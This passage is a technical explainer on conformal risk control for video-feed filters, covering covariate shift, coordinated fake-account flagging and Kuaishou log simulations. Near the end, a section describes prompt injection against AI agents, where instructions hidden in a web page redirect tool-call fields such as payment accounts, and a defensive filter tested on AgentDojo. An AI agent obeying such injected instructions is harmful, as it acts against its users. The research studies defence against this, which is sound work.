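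Simulations in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) also show that large errors in the estimated weights can have little effect on the threshold. The simulations used 2,000 calibration points and a permitted error rate of 0.1. In most settings, the error that the estimated weights caused in the distribution of scores was 9 to 56 times smaller than the average error of the weights themselves, and the thresholds performed about as well as those with the true weights. Weights estimated from five features had an average error of 0.69 but caused an error of only 0.003 in the distribution of scores, since most of the error was in features unrelated to the scores. These weights were still unusable for a guarantee about one particular calibration set, because the largest was 36, which required a safety margin of 0.20, twice the permitted error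 rate.

Platforms can cap the weights to prevent such extremes, but this introduces bias. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes learning the capped weights directly, and measures the weight lost to the cap as the average difference between the true and capped weights. Suppose newcomers are 1% of a very large calibration set but 30% of test users, so their weight is 30. Capping it at 6 gives an average difference of 0.24, and the weighted calibration set then represents a population with 8% newcomers. The estimated unfiltered risk is 0.0019, so the filter cuts it by about 21%. If everyone's risk falls by the same proportion, the realised risk is about 0.0024, which is 58% above α.

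### Weighting by the probability that an account is genuine

Instead of deleting suspected fake accounts, a platform could weight each calibration account by the estimated probability that it is genuine. If the estimate uses only features, the weights correct the mix of features but leave the fake flags in place. The accounts that share a set of features still include some fakes, and coordinated fakes flag differently from the honest users they resemble. The covariate shift assumption rules out this kind of difference.

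If the 40 fake accounts that each keep two flags look the same as 360 honest accounts, every account in this group of 400 gets a weight of 0.9. The fakes' losses then add 3.6 to the weighted sum instead of 4, where the limit is about 4.9. If the fakes were spread evenly over all types of account, every account would have the same weight and the correction would have no effect.

The right weight is the ratio between honest users and all accounts with the same features and the same flags. By Bayes' rule, this is

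$$w(\text{features},\text{flags})=\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid \text{features},\text{flags})}{1-\beta}.$$

Weights based only on features are correct if fake and genuine accounts with the same features flag in the same way, or if the features identify every fake account with certainty. Otherwise, the platform has to model how the probability that an account is genuine depends on its flagging.

Suppose four of the 360 honest look-alikes also keep two flags each. Then 44 accounts share this pattern and four of them are honest, so each gets a 1/11 probability of being honest. Their weighted losses sum to 44 × 0.1/11 = 0.4, which equals what the four honest accounts contribute by themselves. The platform only needs to know what share of the accounts with each pattern is honest, not which ones are. The weights never exceed 1/(1 − β), or 1.01 here, so they avoid the instability of ordinary likelihood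 ratios.

Getting the probabilities right is the hard part. A model trained on last month's fake accounts may miss this month's campaign. If it treats all heavy flaggers as suspect, it will hide the risk to honest ones, as a screen based on flagging rates does.

However, a manual review is feasible because flags are rare. An account with no flags adds nothing to the sum of losses, so reviewers would need to check only accounts with at least one flag. In the running example, there are fewer than 200 of these, including the 40 fakes. For accounts with no flags, an upper limit on the number of fakes is enough. Reviewers would have to judge authenticity on evidence other than the flags, and they would still struggle with real people who flag for money.

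### Calibrating each group separately

If a platform knows which group every user belongs to, it can choose a separate threshold for each group, without weights or a forecast of the future mix. The guarantee then holds within each group even if the groups' shares of users change, as long as the people in each group keep flagging as before.

The following comparison of the main options assumes 400,000 calibration users, 10% of them newcomers, and a test group that is 30% newcomers. It also assumes that a shared threshold reduces risk by the same proportion for newcomers and other users.

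| Calibration rule | Newcomers' risk | Established users' risk | Average at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 0.0049 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| Target divided by M = 3 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |
| Weighted rule | 0.0032 | 0.0007 | 0.0015 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

The weighted rule and separate thresholds both meet the target on average, but under the weighted rule, newcomers face more than four times the risk that established users do. Separate thresholds filter mainly the feeds of newcomers, who flag more, and leave established users' feeds almost unchanged.

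Separate thresholds need more data, because the rule includes the full allowance for the unseen user in every group. Even if nobody in a group of n calibration users flags anything, the left-hand side of the rule is 1/(n + 1), which is at most 0.0015 only when n is at least 666. The 400 newcomers in a calibration set of 4,000 are too few, so the filter would remove everything from every newcomer's feed. Splitting the 4,000 users evenly allows at most six groups, and none of them could keep a single flag.

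Small groups are also easier targets for coordinated flagging. A group with 1,000 calibration users may keep only ten flags, so five accounts with two surviving flags each would reach that limit.

### Covering a whole class of shifts

People belong to several groups at once, such as newcomers and speakers of a particular language. A separate threshold for every combination would soon run out of data. An earlier method for prediction sets could already protect overlapping groups, and Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to conformal risk control. Their threshold varies with the user's features, and without any regularisation it satisfies

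$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big(L(\hat\lambda(X))-\alpha\big)\big]\;\le\;0$$

for every non-negative function f in a class that the platform chooses in advance.

Each f corresponds to a population to protect. If f is 1 for everyone, the formula is the ordinary guarantee. If f is 1 for newcomers and 0 for everyone else, the formula bounds newcomers' average risk by α. If f is proportional to a likelihood ratio, the formula bounds average risk by α in the shifted population with that ratio. The platform therefore doesn't have to know which shift will occur, as long as the shift's likelihood ratio belongs to the class.

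For overlapping groups, the class contains every weighted sum of group memberships. The threshold has the same form, with a base value plus an adjustment for each group the user belongs to. An optimisation routine sets the adjustments so that the average loss within each group is α, counting an imaginary loss of 1 for the test user along with the calibration losses. A newcomer who speaks French gets both adjustments, and the platform needs no separate calibration set for that combination. The guarantee holds for newcomers as a whole and for French speakers as a whole, but not for French-speaking newcomers specifically.

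This reduces the number of groups that need their own data, but each of those groups still needs at least 666 calibration users at an α of 0.0015. With fewer, the imaginary loss alone exceeds the group's limit.

Blot and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the class when no natural groups exist. For image segmentation, they train a neural network to predict the threshold that keeps each image's risk below α, and use its last internal layer as the features. The guarantee covers all shifts whose ratios are linear in those features. A similar network for the feed would predict how strict a filter each user needs. If the platform penalises complicated thresholds to avoid overfitting, the penalty adds a term to the bound, so the limit may no longer be exactly α.

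None of this covers fake accounts by itself, because the platform doesn't observe whether an account is authentic. A campaign could also change how newcomers flag without changing their number, and no class of functions based on features includes such a shift.

### A threshold for each user

In March 2026, De Toni and colleagues proposed calibrating each user's filter on that user's own history. Flags from coordinated accounts would then affect only those accounts' own filters. In their simulations, this prevented most of the damage that coordinated flagging did to other people's feeds.

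For a user u with $Q_u$ calibration observations, the platform takes the smallest λ that satisfies

$$\frac{Q_u\,\hat R_u(\lambda)+1}{Q_u+1}\le\alpha,\qquad \hat R_u(\lambda)=\frac{1}{Q_u}\sum_{j=1}^{Q_u}R\big(S_\lambda(u,k)\big),$$

where $R(S_\lambda(u,k))$ is the flagged share of the user's list of k videos at threshold λ.

The printed formula contains a mistake. Nothing inside the sum depends on j, so the average of its $Q_u$ terms is the risk of one list. For a list of twenty, that risk is either zero or at least 0.05, so the rule would have to remove every flagged video for any α below 0.05.

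The average is presumably meant to be over separate observations, but the paper doesn't make clear whether an observation is a single video or a whole list. It describes the calibration set as interactions between the user and individual videos, while its risk function applies to whole lists. As with groups, 1/(Q_u + 1) must be at most 0.0015, so a user needs at least 666 observations, and 666 lists is far more history than 666 videos. With fewer observations, no threshold passes and the rule falls back to maximum filtering.

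| At α = 0.0015 | Each observation is a video | Each observation is a list of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum history | 666 videos | 666 lists, or 13,320 videos |
| Minimum history that allows one surviving flag | 1,333 videos | 699 lists, or 13,980 videos |
| Time to reach the minimum at 150 videos a day | 4 to 5 days | about 3 months |

The rate of 150 videos a day is roughly the median in the filtered KuaiRand sample, so many users would take longer. The platform also needs part of each user's history to train the ranker and the flag predictor.

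Oddly, the rule gives maximum filtering to a light user who has watched 500 videos without flagging any, but no filtering to someone who has watched 1,500 and flagged one. If the platform instead promises each user a 25% cut from their own flagging rate, it needs the most data from people who rarely flag. For a user who flags 0.05% of videos, α would be 0.000375 and the platform would need at least 2,666 observations.

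Unlike the other methods, a personal threshold with enough history guarantees a limit on each person's average risk over time, so better-than-promised feeds for other people can't offset a poor feed for one user. Coordinated accounts could still corrupt the shared flag predictor. The guarantee would hold, but the filter would have to remove more harmless videos to meet it.

#### New users

A new user has no history to calibrate on. De Toni and colleagues suggest starting with a preset tolerance for risk and refining it as feedback accumulates, or borrowing the tolerance of friends or of users who behave similarly. Neither option gives a guarantee specific to the new user, and borrowing also makes manipulation possible again, since coordinated accounts could befriend newcomers or imitate their viewing habits.

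A platform could instead start each new user on a group threshold calibrated on data from other users' first weeks, then switch to a personal threshold once the user has watched enough videos. Until the switch, the guarantee would hold on average over new users. Fake accounts in the calibration group could still affect the guarantee, but only during that period.

#### Changing tastes

Personal calibration assumes that one user's past and future observations are exchangeable, instead of assuming that users are exchangeable with each other. This assumption fails when the user's tastes change. Suppose a user has flagged 4 of 4,000 videos. The rule allows 5 flags, so it removes nothing. The user then starts to flag 0.5% of videos, more than three times α. After another 4,000 videos without a filter, the full history would contain 24 flags and the rule would allow 11. If the filter cuts old and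 new flags in the same proportion, the user's current risk is still about 0.0023, which is above α.

Calibrating on the latest 4,000 videos would solve this, since the rule would allow 5 of 20 flags and reduce the risk to 0.00125. A shorter window adapts faster, but it needs at least 666 observations. If each observation is a list, the filter must rely on about three months of viewing, and many people's interests probably change in that time.

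It is harder to notice when a user becomes more tolerant. Once the filter is running, the platform no longer learns whether the user would have flagged the removed videos, so it can't measure what would happen at a looser threshold. It could find out by occasionally showing an unfiltered list, but the user would then see some unwanted videos.

### Defences that assume a limited number of bad accounts

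Robust statistics includes methods for data in which up to K of the Q points may be arbitrarily wrong. De Toni and colleagues distinguish coordinated flagging from the forged data in earlier work on adversarial conformal prediction, because the coordinated accounts only use the ordinary "Not Interested" button. The distinction has little effect on the calibration rule, since in both cases the platform must handle K losses that don't come from honest users.

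The cap K is enough to keep honest users' risk at or below α, because the earlier correction for silent accounts works however the fakes behave. But that correction doesn't prevent excessive filtering.

No method can guarantee both protections from a cap alone. Imagine two platforms on which 1% of accounts have a risk of 0.1 at the chosen threshold. On one platform these accounts belong to honest people who flag a lot, and on the other they are fake. The calibration data look the same, so any rule chooses thresholds the same way on both. To keep the honest average at 0.0015 on the first platform, the rule must hold the other 99% of accounts to an average risk of about 0.0005. It then does the same on the second platform, where those accounts are the only honest ones and a risk of 0.0015 would have been acceptable. The corrected bound gives the same limit for the 40 fake accounts, so a better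 calibration rule can't avoid the extra filtering without more information about who is genuine.

**Trimming** limits the filtering but gives up the guarantee. At each threshold, the platform drops the K accounts with the highest losses and calibrates on the rest. With K = 40, this removes the 40 fakes that keep two flags each, provided that honest users have at most one. If there are no fakes, trimming leaves out the losses of 40 honest people. Even if each has only one flag, the honest average can reach about 0.0017. To restore the guarantee, the platform would have to add back the largest possible loss for each of those 40 people. That totals 40, and the rule allows a sum of about 5.

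Splitting the calibration set works when only a few accounts are bad. The platform randomly divides the users into groups, calculates a threshold for each, and uses the median. As long as fewer than half of the groups contain a bad account, the median stays within the range of thresholds from the clean groups. With 400,000 users in 100 groups of 4,000, this protects against any 49 bad accounts, or about 0.01% of the total. If 1% of accounts were bad, each group would contain about 40 and the protection would fail. Using the median also requires a separate proof that the expected risk stays below α.

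**Capping each account's loss** is more practical, but it changes the guarantee. Suppose the platform assigns a fixed loss of 0.05 to any list with at least one flagged video. The largest possible loss B is then 0.05, which also shrinks the allowance for the unseen user. The rule now allows a total loss of 5.95, or 119 lists with a flag among 4,000 users. An account that flags everything counts as only one of those 119 lists, whereas five such accounts would reach the limit under the original rule.

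The 40 fake accounts would still take 40 places and leave 79 for honest users. If honest users' 158 flags were all in different lists, the number of their lists with flags would have to fall by half, compared with a cut of 87% under the original rule. The capped loss also never rises as the filter tightens, as long as nothing refills the list, so it avoids the earlier problem with risks defined as shares. But the platform can promise only that at most 3% of users will see a flagged video. A list with ten unwanted videos counts the same as a list with one, so the guarantee gives little protection to the people whose feeds are worst.

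## Simulations on logged data from the Kuaishou video platform

The proofs bound how much honest users' risk can change, but not how much a stricter filter worsens the feed. The available measurements of that effect come from simulations in which De Toni and colleagues replayed a month of Kuaishou logs. Their 2025 study tested the filter on ordinary users, and their 2026 study repeated the test with coordinated accounts in the calibration set.

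### Replaying the logs

The 2025 experiment started from users who had flagged at least one video during the month. The researchers kept only videos that at least one person had watched more than once, to test repeats as replacements for filtered videos. This left 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than 3 million views. They set the repeat views aside and randomly split the remaining views into 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

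The simulations split views instead of users, so the same person can appear in both calibration and testing, which makes the test easier than real deployment. Suppose 20 heavy flaggers produce half of all the flags in a calibration set of 4,000 users. A fresh sample of 4,000 would contain about 20 such users, give or take four or five, and that variation alone would move the average risk by about 11%. The variation disappears if the same 20 people are in both groups. A random split also mixes earlier and later views, so the test includes no change in tastes over time. The 2025 results therefore come from conditions in which the filter's assumptions hold almost perfectly, and they are weak evidence of how it would perform for new users.

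The recommender had two stages. In the first, a model scored every video for a given user, and the filter removed those with scores below λ. The researchers tried four published models for scoring. SiReN and SIGFormer learn from flags as well as positive signals, while LightGCL and GFormer ignore flags. The researchers used LightGCL in most tests, and its score is therefore closer to a measure of how well a video suits the user than to a predicted chance of a flag. In the second stage, a simple neural network ranked the remaining videos by how much of each the user would probably watch, and the top k = 20 formed the list.

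Logs contain no flags for videos that Kuaishou never showed to a user. If the simulated lists included such videos, the videos would have counted as unflagged, and the measured risk would be too low. If the lists included only videos the user had seen, the simulation reordered a feed that Kuaishou had already selected, and its pool was far smaller than a live recommender's. The researchers don't explain in either paper which they did. The second is more likely, because the Recall axis in De Toni and colleagues' charts runs to about 0.6, which would be remarkably high for twenty videos picked from 117,695.

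### Measuring the quality of a list

Both studies measure quality with Recall and nDCG, two standard scores between 0 and 1. Neither paper defines them, so the definitions below are the usual ones.

Recall@20 is the share of a user's relevant test videos that appear in the list of twenty. If ten test videos are relevant and the list contains four of them, Recall@20 is 0.4.

nDCG@20, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also depends on the order. Each video's relevance $g_i$ counts for less the further down the list it appears, and the total is divided by the highest total that any ordering could achieve:

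$$\mathrm{nDCG@20}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible list}} .$$

If only one video is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that video comes first and 0.5 when it comes third. The papers don't specify what makes a video relevant. Since the ranker predicts watch time, relevance probably depends on how much of the video the user watched.

### Removing videos or replacing them

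The researchers compared two ways of filtering. The first only removes videos, so the list may have fewer than twenty. The second also adds videos that the user has already watched for some time and not flagged. It ranks these repeats by their original watch time in the same pool as the new videos, so a repeat with a long first viewing can displace a new video that passed the filter.

Averaged over ten runs, users' flags fell by at least the requested percentage for both approaches and all four models. Removal tended to overshoot, partly because of the allowance for the unseen user. In the running example, requesting a cut of more than 87.5% would push α below that allowance, so the filter would have to remove every new video.

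The two approaches differed more in quality. Under removal, nDCG dropped sharply as the requested cut grew, because fewer videos were left. It also fell under replacement but stayed higher. Recall fell under both, partly because the researchers kept all test videos out of the pool of repeats. A repeat could never count as a relevant test video, even if the user would have enjoyed watching it again. When users asked for no unwanted videos at all, removal left them with empty lists and replacement left them with only repeats, sometimes fewer than twenty.

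The choice of model affected how many videos the filter had to replace, but not whether it met its target. SiReN and SIGFormer needed more replacements than the other two models for the same cut, even though they learn from flags. The researchers think flags were too rare for these models to learn much from them. They used LightGCL for the remaining experiments because it performed best, so a platform with a weaker model can expect to lose more quality than in the later results.

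These results all come from one dataset. *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations*, an overview of newly accepted journal articles, describes a follow-up in which the same researchers tested the filter on KuaiRand and on Yambda-500m, a music-streaming dataset with dislikes. The filter reduced unwanted items by a controllable amount on both datasets, so the basic result is less likely to be specific to Kuaishou, but the overview mentions no test with coordinated accounts.

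### When users flag a repeat

Replacing videos with repeats achieved the requested reduction only when the researchers screened the repeats by watch time. Without the screen, the filter fell short because some users flagged videos on the second viewing that they had not flagged on the first. De Toni and colleagues call this a form of distribution shift between calibration and testing.

The users and their tastes were the same in calibration and testing. The mismatch seems to come from how the experiment counted repeated videos. In calibration, a repeated video apparently counted as safe if the user hadn't flagged it the first time, while the test also counted flags from the second viewing.

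Such flags are rare, but they matter because flags of any kind are rare. In the Kuaishou logs, users flagged about 0.11% of repeated videos only on the second viewing. Suppose half of every list in the running example consists of unscreened repeats. The true risk is then about 0.00055 higher than the risk recorded in the calibration data. A filter that lowered the recorded risk to exactly 0.0015 would have a true risk of about 0.00205, slightly more than with no filter.

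Requiring some watch time on the first viewing solved the problem in the experiment, because it excluded at least three quarters of the videos that users flagged only the second time. When the researchers instead required users to have watched more than 50% or more than 100% of the video, the filter still met its target, but it had fewer repeats to choose from and its results moved closer to those of plain removal. The 50% requirement also slightly raised the flag rate among the remaining repeats, because a few flagged videos with long first viewings made up more of a smaller pool.

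A platform could also avoid the mismatch by counting second-viewing flags during calibration. The recorded risk would then be accurate, but there would be a limit to how much the filter could reduce it. If unscreened repeats have a risk of 0.0011, a list of only these repeats still has that risk, so in the running example no threshold could reliably cut the average by more than 45%.

### Light and heavy flaggers under one threshold

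The 2025 study also compared people who flagged less than 0.1% of their videos with people who flagged more. The light flaggers got a larger percentage cut at lower values of α. The paper uses α for both the permitted risk and the size of the requested cut, so a "lower α" could mean either a strict target or a mild one. Quality, measured by nDCG, was about the same for both groups.

Either way, the difference matters if the mix of users changes. Suppose 60% of calibration users are light flaggers, with an unfiltered risk of 0.0005, and 40% are heavy flaggers, with an unfiltered risk of 0.00425. The average is 0.002. A threshold that halves the light flaggers' risk and cuts the heavy flaggers' risk by about 21% lowers the average to the requested 0.0015.

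If heavy flaggers then become 60% of users, the average risk at the same threshold is about 0.0021, 42% above α. The percentage cut also shrinks, from 25% to about 23%, because the threshold helps heavy flaggers less. A platform that promises only a percentage cut would also miss its target, but by much less.

### Adding coordinated accounts

For the 2026 study, De Toni and colleagues reused LightGCL and the same calibration and test data. They turned randomly chosen calibration users into coordinated accounts and measured the effect on honest users in the test data. They mention shares of coordinated accounts of up to 10%, but their charts cover 0.1% to 1%, or about 4 to 40 accounts in a calibration set of roughly 4,000.

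The accounts flagged 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw. In the most damaging version, they chose videos using the filter's scores, which ordinary users don't have access to. In other versions, they used information visible in the app, flagged everything in one common category, or picked videos at random.

The lowest flagging rate, labelled 0.1%, may have been higher in practice. The researchers round the number of flags up to a whole number, so every account flags at least one video. An account with 100 videos in the calibration data, which is about the average, would get one flag at both the 0.1% and the 1% setting. The researchers describe 0.1% as close to what real users do, but an account that flags one video in 100 is in the top 4% of flaggers in the Kuaishou sample. The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers don't specify whether the count covers only calibration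 videos.

Adding the coordinated accounts sharply reduced honest users' realised risk, which had already met the target without them. The gap was therefore negative, as the corrected bound predicts when fake accounts have a risk above α. The size of the drop depended on how the accounts chose their videos. The researchers kept α fixed when they added the accounts, which led to more extra filtering than a percentage target calculated from the manipulated logs would have.

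The simulations could not show the opposite effect, in which honest users' risk rises above α. Silent accounts, which never flag anything, can cause this, but every simulated account flagged something, and the data exclude real people who never flag. The effect would have been hard to detect at these sizes anyway, because 40 silent accounts among 4,000 raise the bound on honest users' risk by only 1%.

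### Why so few accounts matter

A coordinated account that flags 10% of its videos produces two flags per list, the same number that 50 average users produce together in the running example. The table shows how quickly such accounts use up the 100 permitted flags if the filter removes none of their flags.

| Coordinated accounts | Share of calibration users | Flags they use up | Flags left for honest users | Cut in honest users' flags |
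|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 8 | 92 | 42% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 16 | 84 | 47% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 40 | 60 | 62% |
| 40 | 1% | 80 | 20 | 87% |

The same 40 coordinated accounts would hardly matter if flags were common. If the average user flagged one video in every list, there would be 4,000 flags without a filter, and a 25% cut would allow about 2,980. The accounts' 80 flags would account for less than 3% of that limit.

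The table probably understates the effect of accounts with inside knowledge. Suppose such an account has 100 videos and flags ten that score as very safe. Its list might include two of them at first. As the filter tightens, it removes the other videos. When only the twenty safest videos are left, they include all ten flagged ones, and the account's risk has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. Eight such accounts would use up as much of the limit as 80 flags. Each time the filter tightens, these accounts' risk rises and forces it to tighten further, although repeats in the list would dilute the effect.

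### The cost to honest users' feeds

To measure the loss of quality, the researchers requested a 25% cut and compared honest users' lists with and without the coordinated accounts. They report a figure called "Reduction", which is the loss divided by the coordinated share:

$$\text{Reduction}(\beta)=\frac{m(0)-m(\beta)}{\beta},$$

where m is nDCG or Recall and β is the coordinated accounts' share of calibration users. A Reduction of 1 means that a group making up 1% of the calibration set lowers the score by 0.01.

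The figure can look alarming because β is so small. A Reduction of 40 at a share of 0.002 is an absolute loss of 40 × 0.002 = 0.08. If nDCG was 0.5 to begin with, it falls to 0.42. The same loss of 0.08 gives a Reduction of 80 at a share of 0.001 but only 8 at a share of 0.01, so values for groups of different sizes are not comparable. Converting the main results back to absolute losses makes them easier to read:

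| Coordinated share | Share of videos flagged | How the accounts chose | Loss of nDCG | Loss of Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Inside knowledge | up to 0.005 | up to 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 10% | Inside knowledge | 0.08 to 0.10 | about 0.60 |
| 0.2% | 10% | Popularity visible in the app | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

The paper's headline result is that 1% of users can reduce nDCG for everyone else by up to 20%. It gives this loss and the losses caused by 0.2% of users as percentages, but doesn't specify whether they are absolute or relative to the original score. The table lists them as absolute because that roughly matches the formula for Reduction. But an absolute Recall loss of 0.60 is hard to believe, because the axis of the 2025 charts runs only to about 0.6, so almost no Recall would be left. If the 60% loss is relative, a Recall of 0.5 would fall to 0.2, which is still severe.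 The nDCG losses are plausible on either reading.

Accounts without inside knowledge did much less damage, and caused hardly any measurable loss when they flagged well under 1% of their videos. At the same number of flags, accounts that relied on popularity or position in the feed kept their own risk at about a tenth of the level that inside knowledge allowed, and did little better than accounts that flagged at random. All versions caused a noticeable loss once they flagged 10% of what they saw. The researchers acknowledge that the largest losses are therefore a worst case, but note that outsiders might be able to approximate a recommender's scores.

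Most of the loss in quality comes from repetition. When 1% of calibration users used inside knowledge to flag 10% of their videos, up to 80% of honest users' recommendations (16 of every 20) were videos they had already seen. In the running example, that rate would produce 64,000 repeats across 4,000 lists, to avoid at most 160 flags. If the filter caused all the repeats, it would fill at least 400 places in the feed with repeats instead of new videos for each flag it prevented.

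These lists are simulated, and nobody measured how people would react to them. De Toni and colleagues argue that even small changes in recommendation quality can be costly, citing work at eBay in which a 2–3% rise in click-through rate accompanied a 6% rise in revenue. But click-through rate in a shop is a different measure from nDCG on old logs, so the eBay result can't be used to estimate what a video platform would lose. A feed with 80% repeats would probably drive some users away, and others might flag the repeats and set off the feedback loop described earlier.

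### Failing to suppress a chosen category

Coordinated accounts might want to hide a particular kind of video rather than make the whole feed worse. To test this, the researchers had one group flag every video in a common category and another flag the same share of videos, about 10%, at random. They measured exposure, the probability that a video from the category appeared in an honest user's top twenty.

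The two groups reduced the category's exposure by about the same amount, whether they made up 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of calibration users. This is because the calibration rule counts flags regardless of which videos they are attached to. More flags make the threshold stricter, but it applies to videos of every category according to their scores.

This result applies only to the threshold, not the whole recommender, because the researchers did not retrain their models on the coordinated flags. Retraining might not have changed much for LightGCL, which ignores flags. But a model that learns from flags could score the targeted category as less safe, and the filter would then remove more of it. Many platforms would presumably want their model to learn from flags, so they shouldn't rely on this result as evidence that they are protected against targeted campaigns.

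The filter can also treat categories unequally without any manipulation. In an appendix, the researchers compare two categories that users flagged at the same rate, about 0.002. Their average scores were 0.604 and 0.576. With a requested cut of 50%, exposure stayed fairly stable for the first category but dropped by nearly 30% for the second. A coordinated group that tightened the threshold could therefore hurt some creators much more than others, even without controlling which ones.

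### Testing personal thresholds

The researchers then tested the personal thresholds from the previous section, which depend only on each user's own flags. They used the most damaging version of the coordinated accounts, which made up 1% of calibration users, and compared honest users' lists under personal and shared thresholds.

Personal thresholds raised nDCG by up to 0.3 and Recall by up to 0.4, and reduced repeats by about 99%. Both methods met the requested cut, but the shared threshold tended to filter more than necessary. With personal thresholds, the filter changed only about 1.5 videos per list on average. The advantage of personal thresholds grew with the requested cut and with the number of videos the coordinated accounts flagged.

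The last two figures for repeats don't quite agree, since going from twenty repeats in a list to 1.5 is a reduction of 92.5%, not 99%. Perhaps they refer to different targets, or the filter removed some of the 1.5 videos without putting a repeat in their place. The gain in Recall also makes the earlier loss of 0.60 more doubtful. If only 0.2% of accounts could lower Recall by that much, a method that ignores their flags should gain more than 0.4 when the coordinated share is 1%, unless personal thresholds themselves lower Recall substantially.

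The comparison doesn't separate two possible sources of improvement. Personal thresholds block other people's flags, but they also suit light flaggers better, because a shared threshold is too strict for them even if every account is honest. To isolate the protection against coordinated accounts, the researchers would have needed to repeat the comparison without those accounts and subtract the difference.

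It is also unclear how the researchers calculated the personal thresholds. The printed rule needs at least 666 observations per user at an α of 0.0015, but users had only about 100 calibration videos on average. Most users would therefore have got maximum filtering, which is incompatible with a change of 1.5 videos per list. The researchers may have dropped the allowance for the unseen observation or set the targets differently. If they dropped the allowance, a user with no flags in the calibration data would get no filtering. At a flagging rate of 0.2%, about four in five users with 100 videos would have no flags. This would explain much of the gain in quality, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

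The results are averages over honest users, so they don't show whether each user's own risk stayed below the target, which is supposed to be the main advantage of personal thresholds. Checking this would take far more data per user. With 100 test videos, a user whose true risk is 0.0015 will usually flag nothing, and so will a user with twice that risk.

The experiment also did not cover new users, who have no history to calibrate on, or changes in users' tastes, because the random split mixes old and new views. Splitting the same logs by date would test for changing tastes, and holding out whole users would test how well a threshold calibrated on other users works for new ones. Neither test would require a live platform.

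## Experiments with measured shift in other filters

The Kuaishou simulations drew calibration and test views from the same month of activity, so honest users barely changed between the two. In other fields, researchers have deliberately made calibration and test data differ and measured the realised risk. Their filters block suspicious actions by AI agents, label images, withhold doubtful answers and screen loan applicants. The nominal risk in these tests is mostly between 2% and 30%, compared with 0.15% for the feed in the running example, so a safety margin that is small for these filters could use up the feed's entire risk allowance.

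### Separate thresholds for the parts of a tool call

AI agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands made up of several fields. A call to send an email, for example, has fields such as the recipient and the body. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, for example to replace the account number in a payment. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, tested a filter that scores each field by how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced it, and blocks fields with high scores. The risk is the share of fields that an attacker changed and the filter let through.

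The researchers sort fields by their role. "Target" fields determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or a payment account, while "content" fields hold text such as the body of an email. A limit on the average over all fields protects target fields poorly, because they are rare. A group that makes up a share p of all fields and has a risk of r contributes pr to the average, so an average of at most α guarantees only

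$$r\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{p}.$$

The group's risk reaches this bound when every violation is in the group. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the study, so a 1% limit on the average would allow attackers to control about 8% of them. Rahman and colleagues prove that a filter that observes only averages must lower its limit to αp, where p is the group's share of fields, to guarantee a risk of α for the group. This is because two datasets can have the same averages but have their violations in different roles.

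The same arithmetic applies to users. With the running example's α, a group that makes up 1% of users could have a risk of 0.15, or three flagged videos in every list of twenty. Honest users are also a group, and applying the formula to them gives the earlier bound for silent accounts.

The experiments came close to the worst case on one benchmark. With a 10% limit on the average, only 2.9% of all fields passed the filter with an attacker's value, but these included every target field under attack. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, attackers controlled 10.5% of target fields with GPT-4o under the same limit, well below the theoretical maximum of about 83%.

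The researchers therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each role, as in the group-wise calibration described earlier. Fields that hold passwords and other credentials were too rare for this, with at most 22 in any calibration set, so the researchers pooled them with target and command fields. The guarantee then covers the average risk over the pool, and the risk for credentials can again reach α divided by their share of the pool.

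To test the filters under shift, Rahman and colleagues recorded six language models from 2024 and 2025 while they were under attack, then replayed the recordings. They froze the thresholds and applied them in eight conditions with new attacks or models. They also calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools and tested on the fourth, which gave 24 combinations of model and tool set. The limit was 2% of target fields throughout.

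| Frozen thresholds | New attacks or models: limit met | Worst risk | New tools: limit met | Worst risk | Harmless fields changed or blocked (new tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no conformal correction | 66% of cases | 2.9% | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One threshold, conformal | 58% | 5.2% | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| One per role, no conformal correction | 100% | 0.0% | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
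| One per role, conformal | 100% | 0.0% | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from separating the roles. The conformal correction did not help when there was only one threshold, because it protected the average over all fields, but it did help on new tools when the thresholds were separate.

In tests without a shift, agents completed about 35% of their tasks with no filter, but only 10% when the filter rejected suspicious calls. Replacing suspicious values with trusted ones raised the completion rate to 25%. These figures are estimates from recordings, and a live agent might have found another way to finish a task after the filter intervened.

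Some of the filter's robustness under shift probably came from being stricter than its 2% limit required. When the researchers recalibrated the separate thresholds on labelled data from the new conditions, the filter met the limit in 97.5% of cases instead of 100%, presumably because the new thresholds let it come closer to the limit. Without the conformal correction, recalibrated thresholds met the limit in 89.4% of cases.

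Rahman and colleagues also apply the general distance bound within each role. If $P_r$ and $Q_r$ are the calibration and test distributions of fields with role r, the risk for that role is at most

$$\alpha+\mathrm{TV}(P_r,Q_r).$$

Changes in other roles, or in how common each role is, don't affect this bound, but a change within the role raises it by as much as a change of the same size raises the general bound. When the researchers gradually added noise to the detector, the risk under separate thresholds passed 2% at a distance of about 0.41, where the bound was 43%.

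They suggest recalibrating when the measured distance approaches such a level. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation between distance and risk was only 0.10 for separate thresholds and 0.19 for a single threshold. In another analysis with increasing detector noise, the risk under separate thresholds never exceeded 1%.

How much protection the limit gives also depends on how common attacks are. In these recordings, attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of target fields. If they targeted only 1% in practice, a 2% limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Calibrating only on fields under attack avoids this problem. People who never flag anything lower the feed's average in the same way.

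### Inferring the mix of test cases

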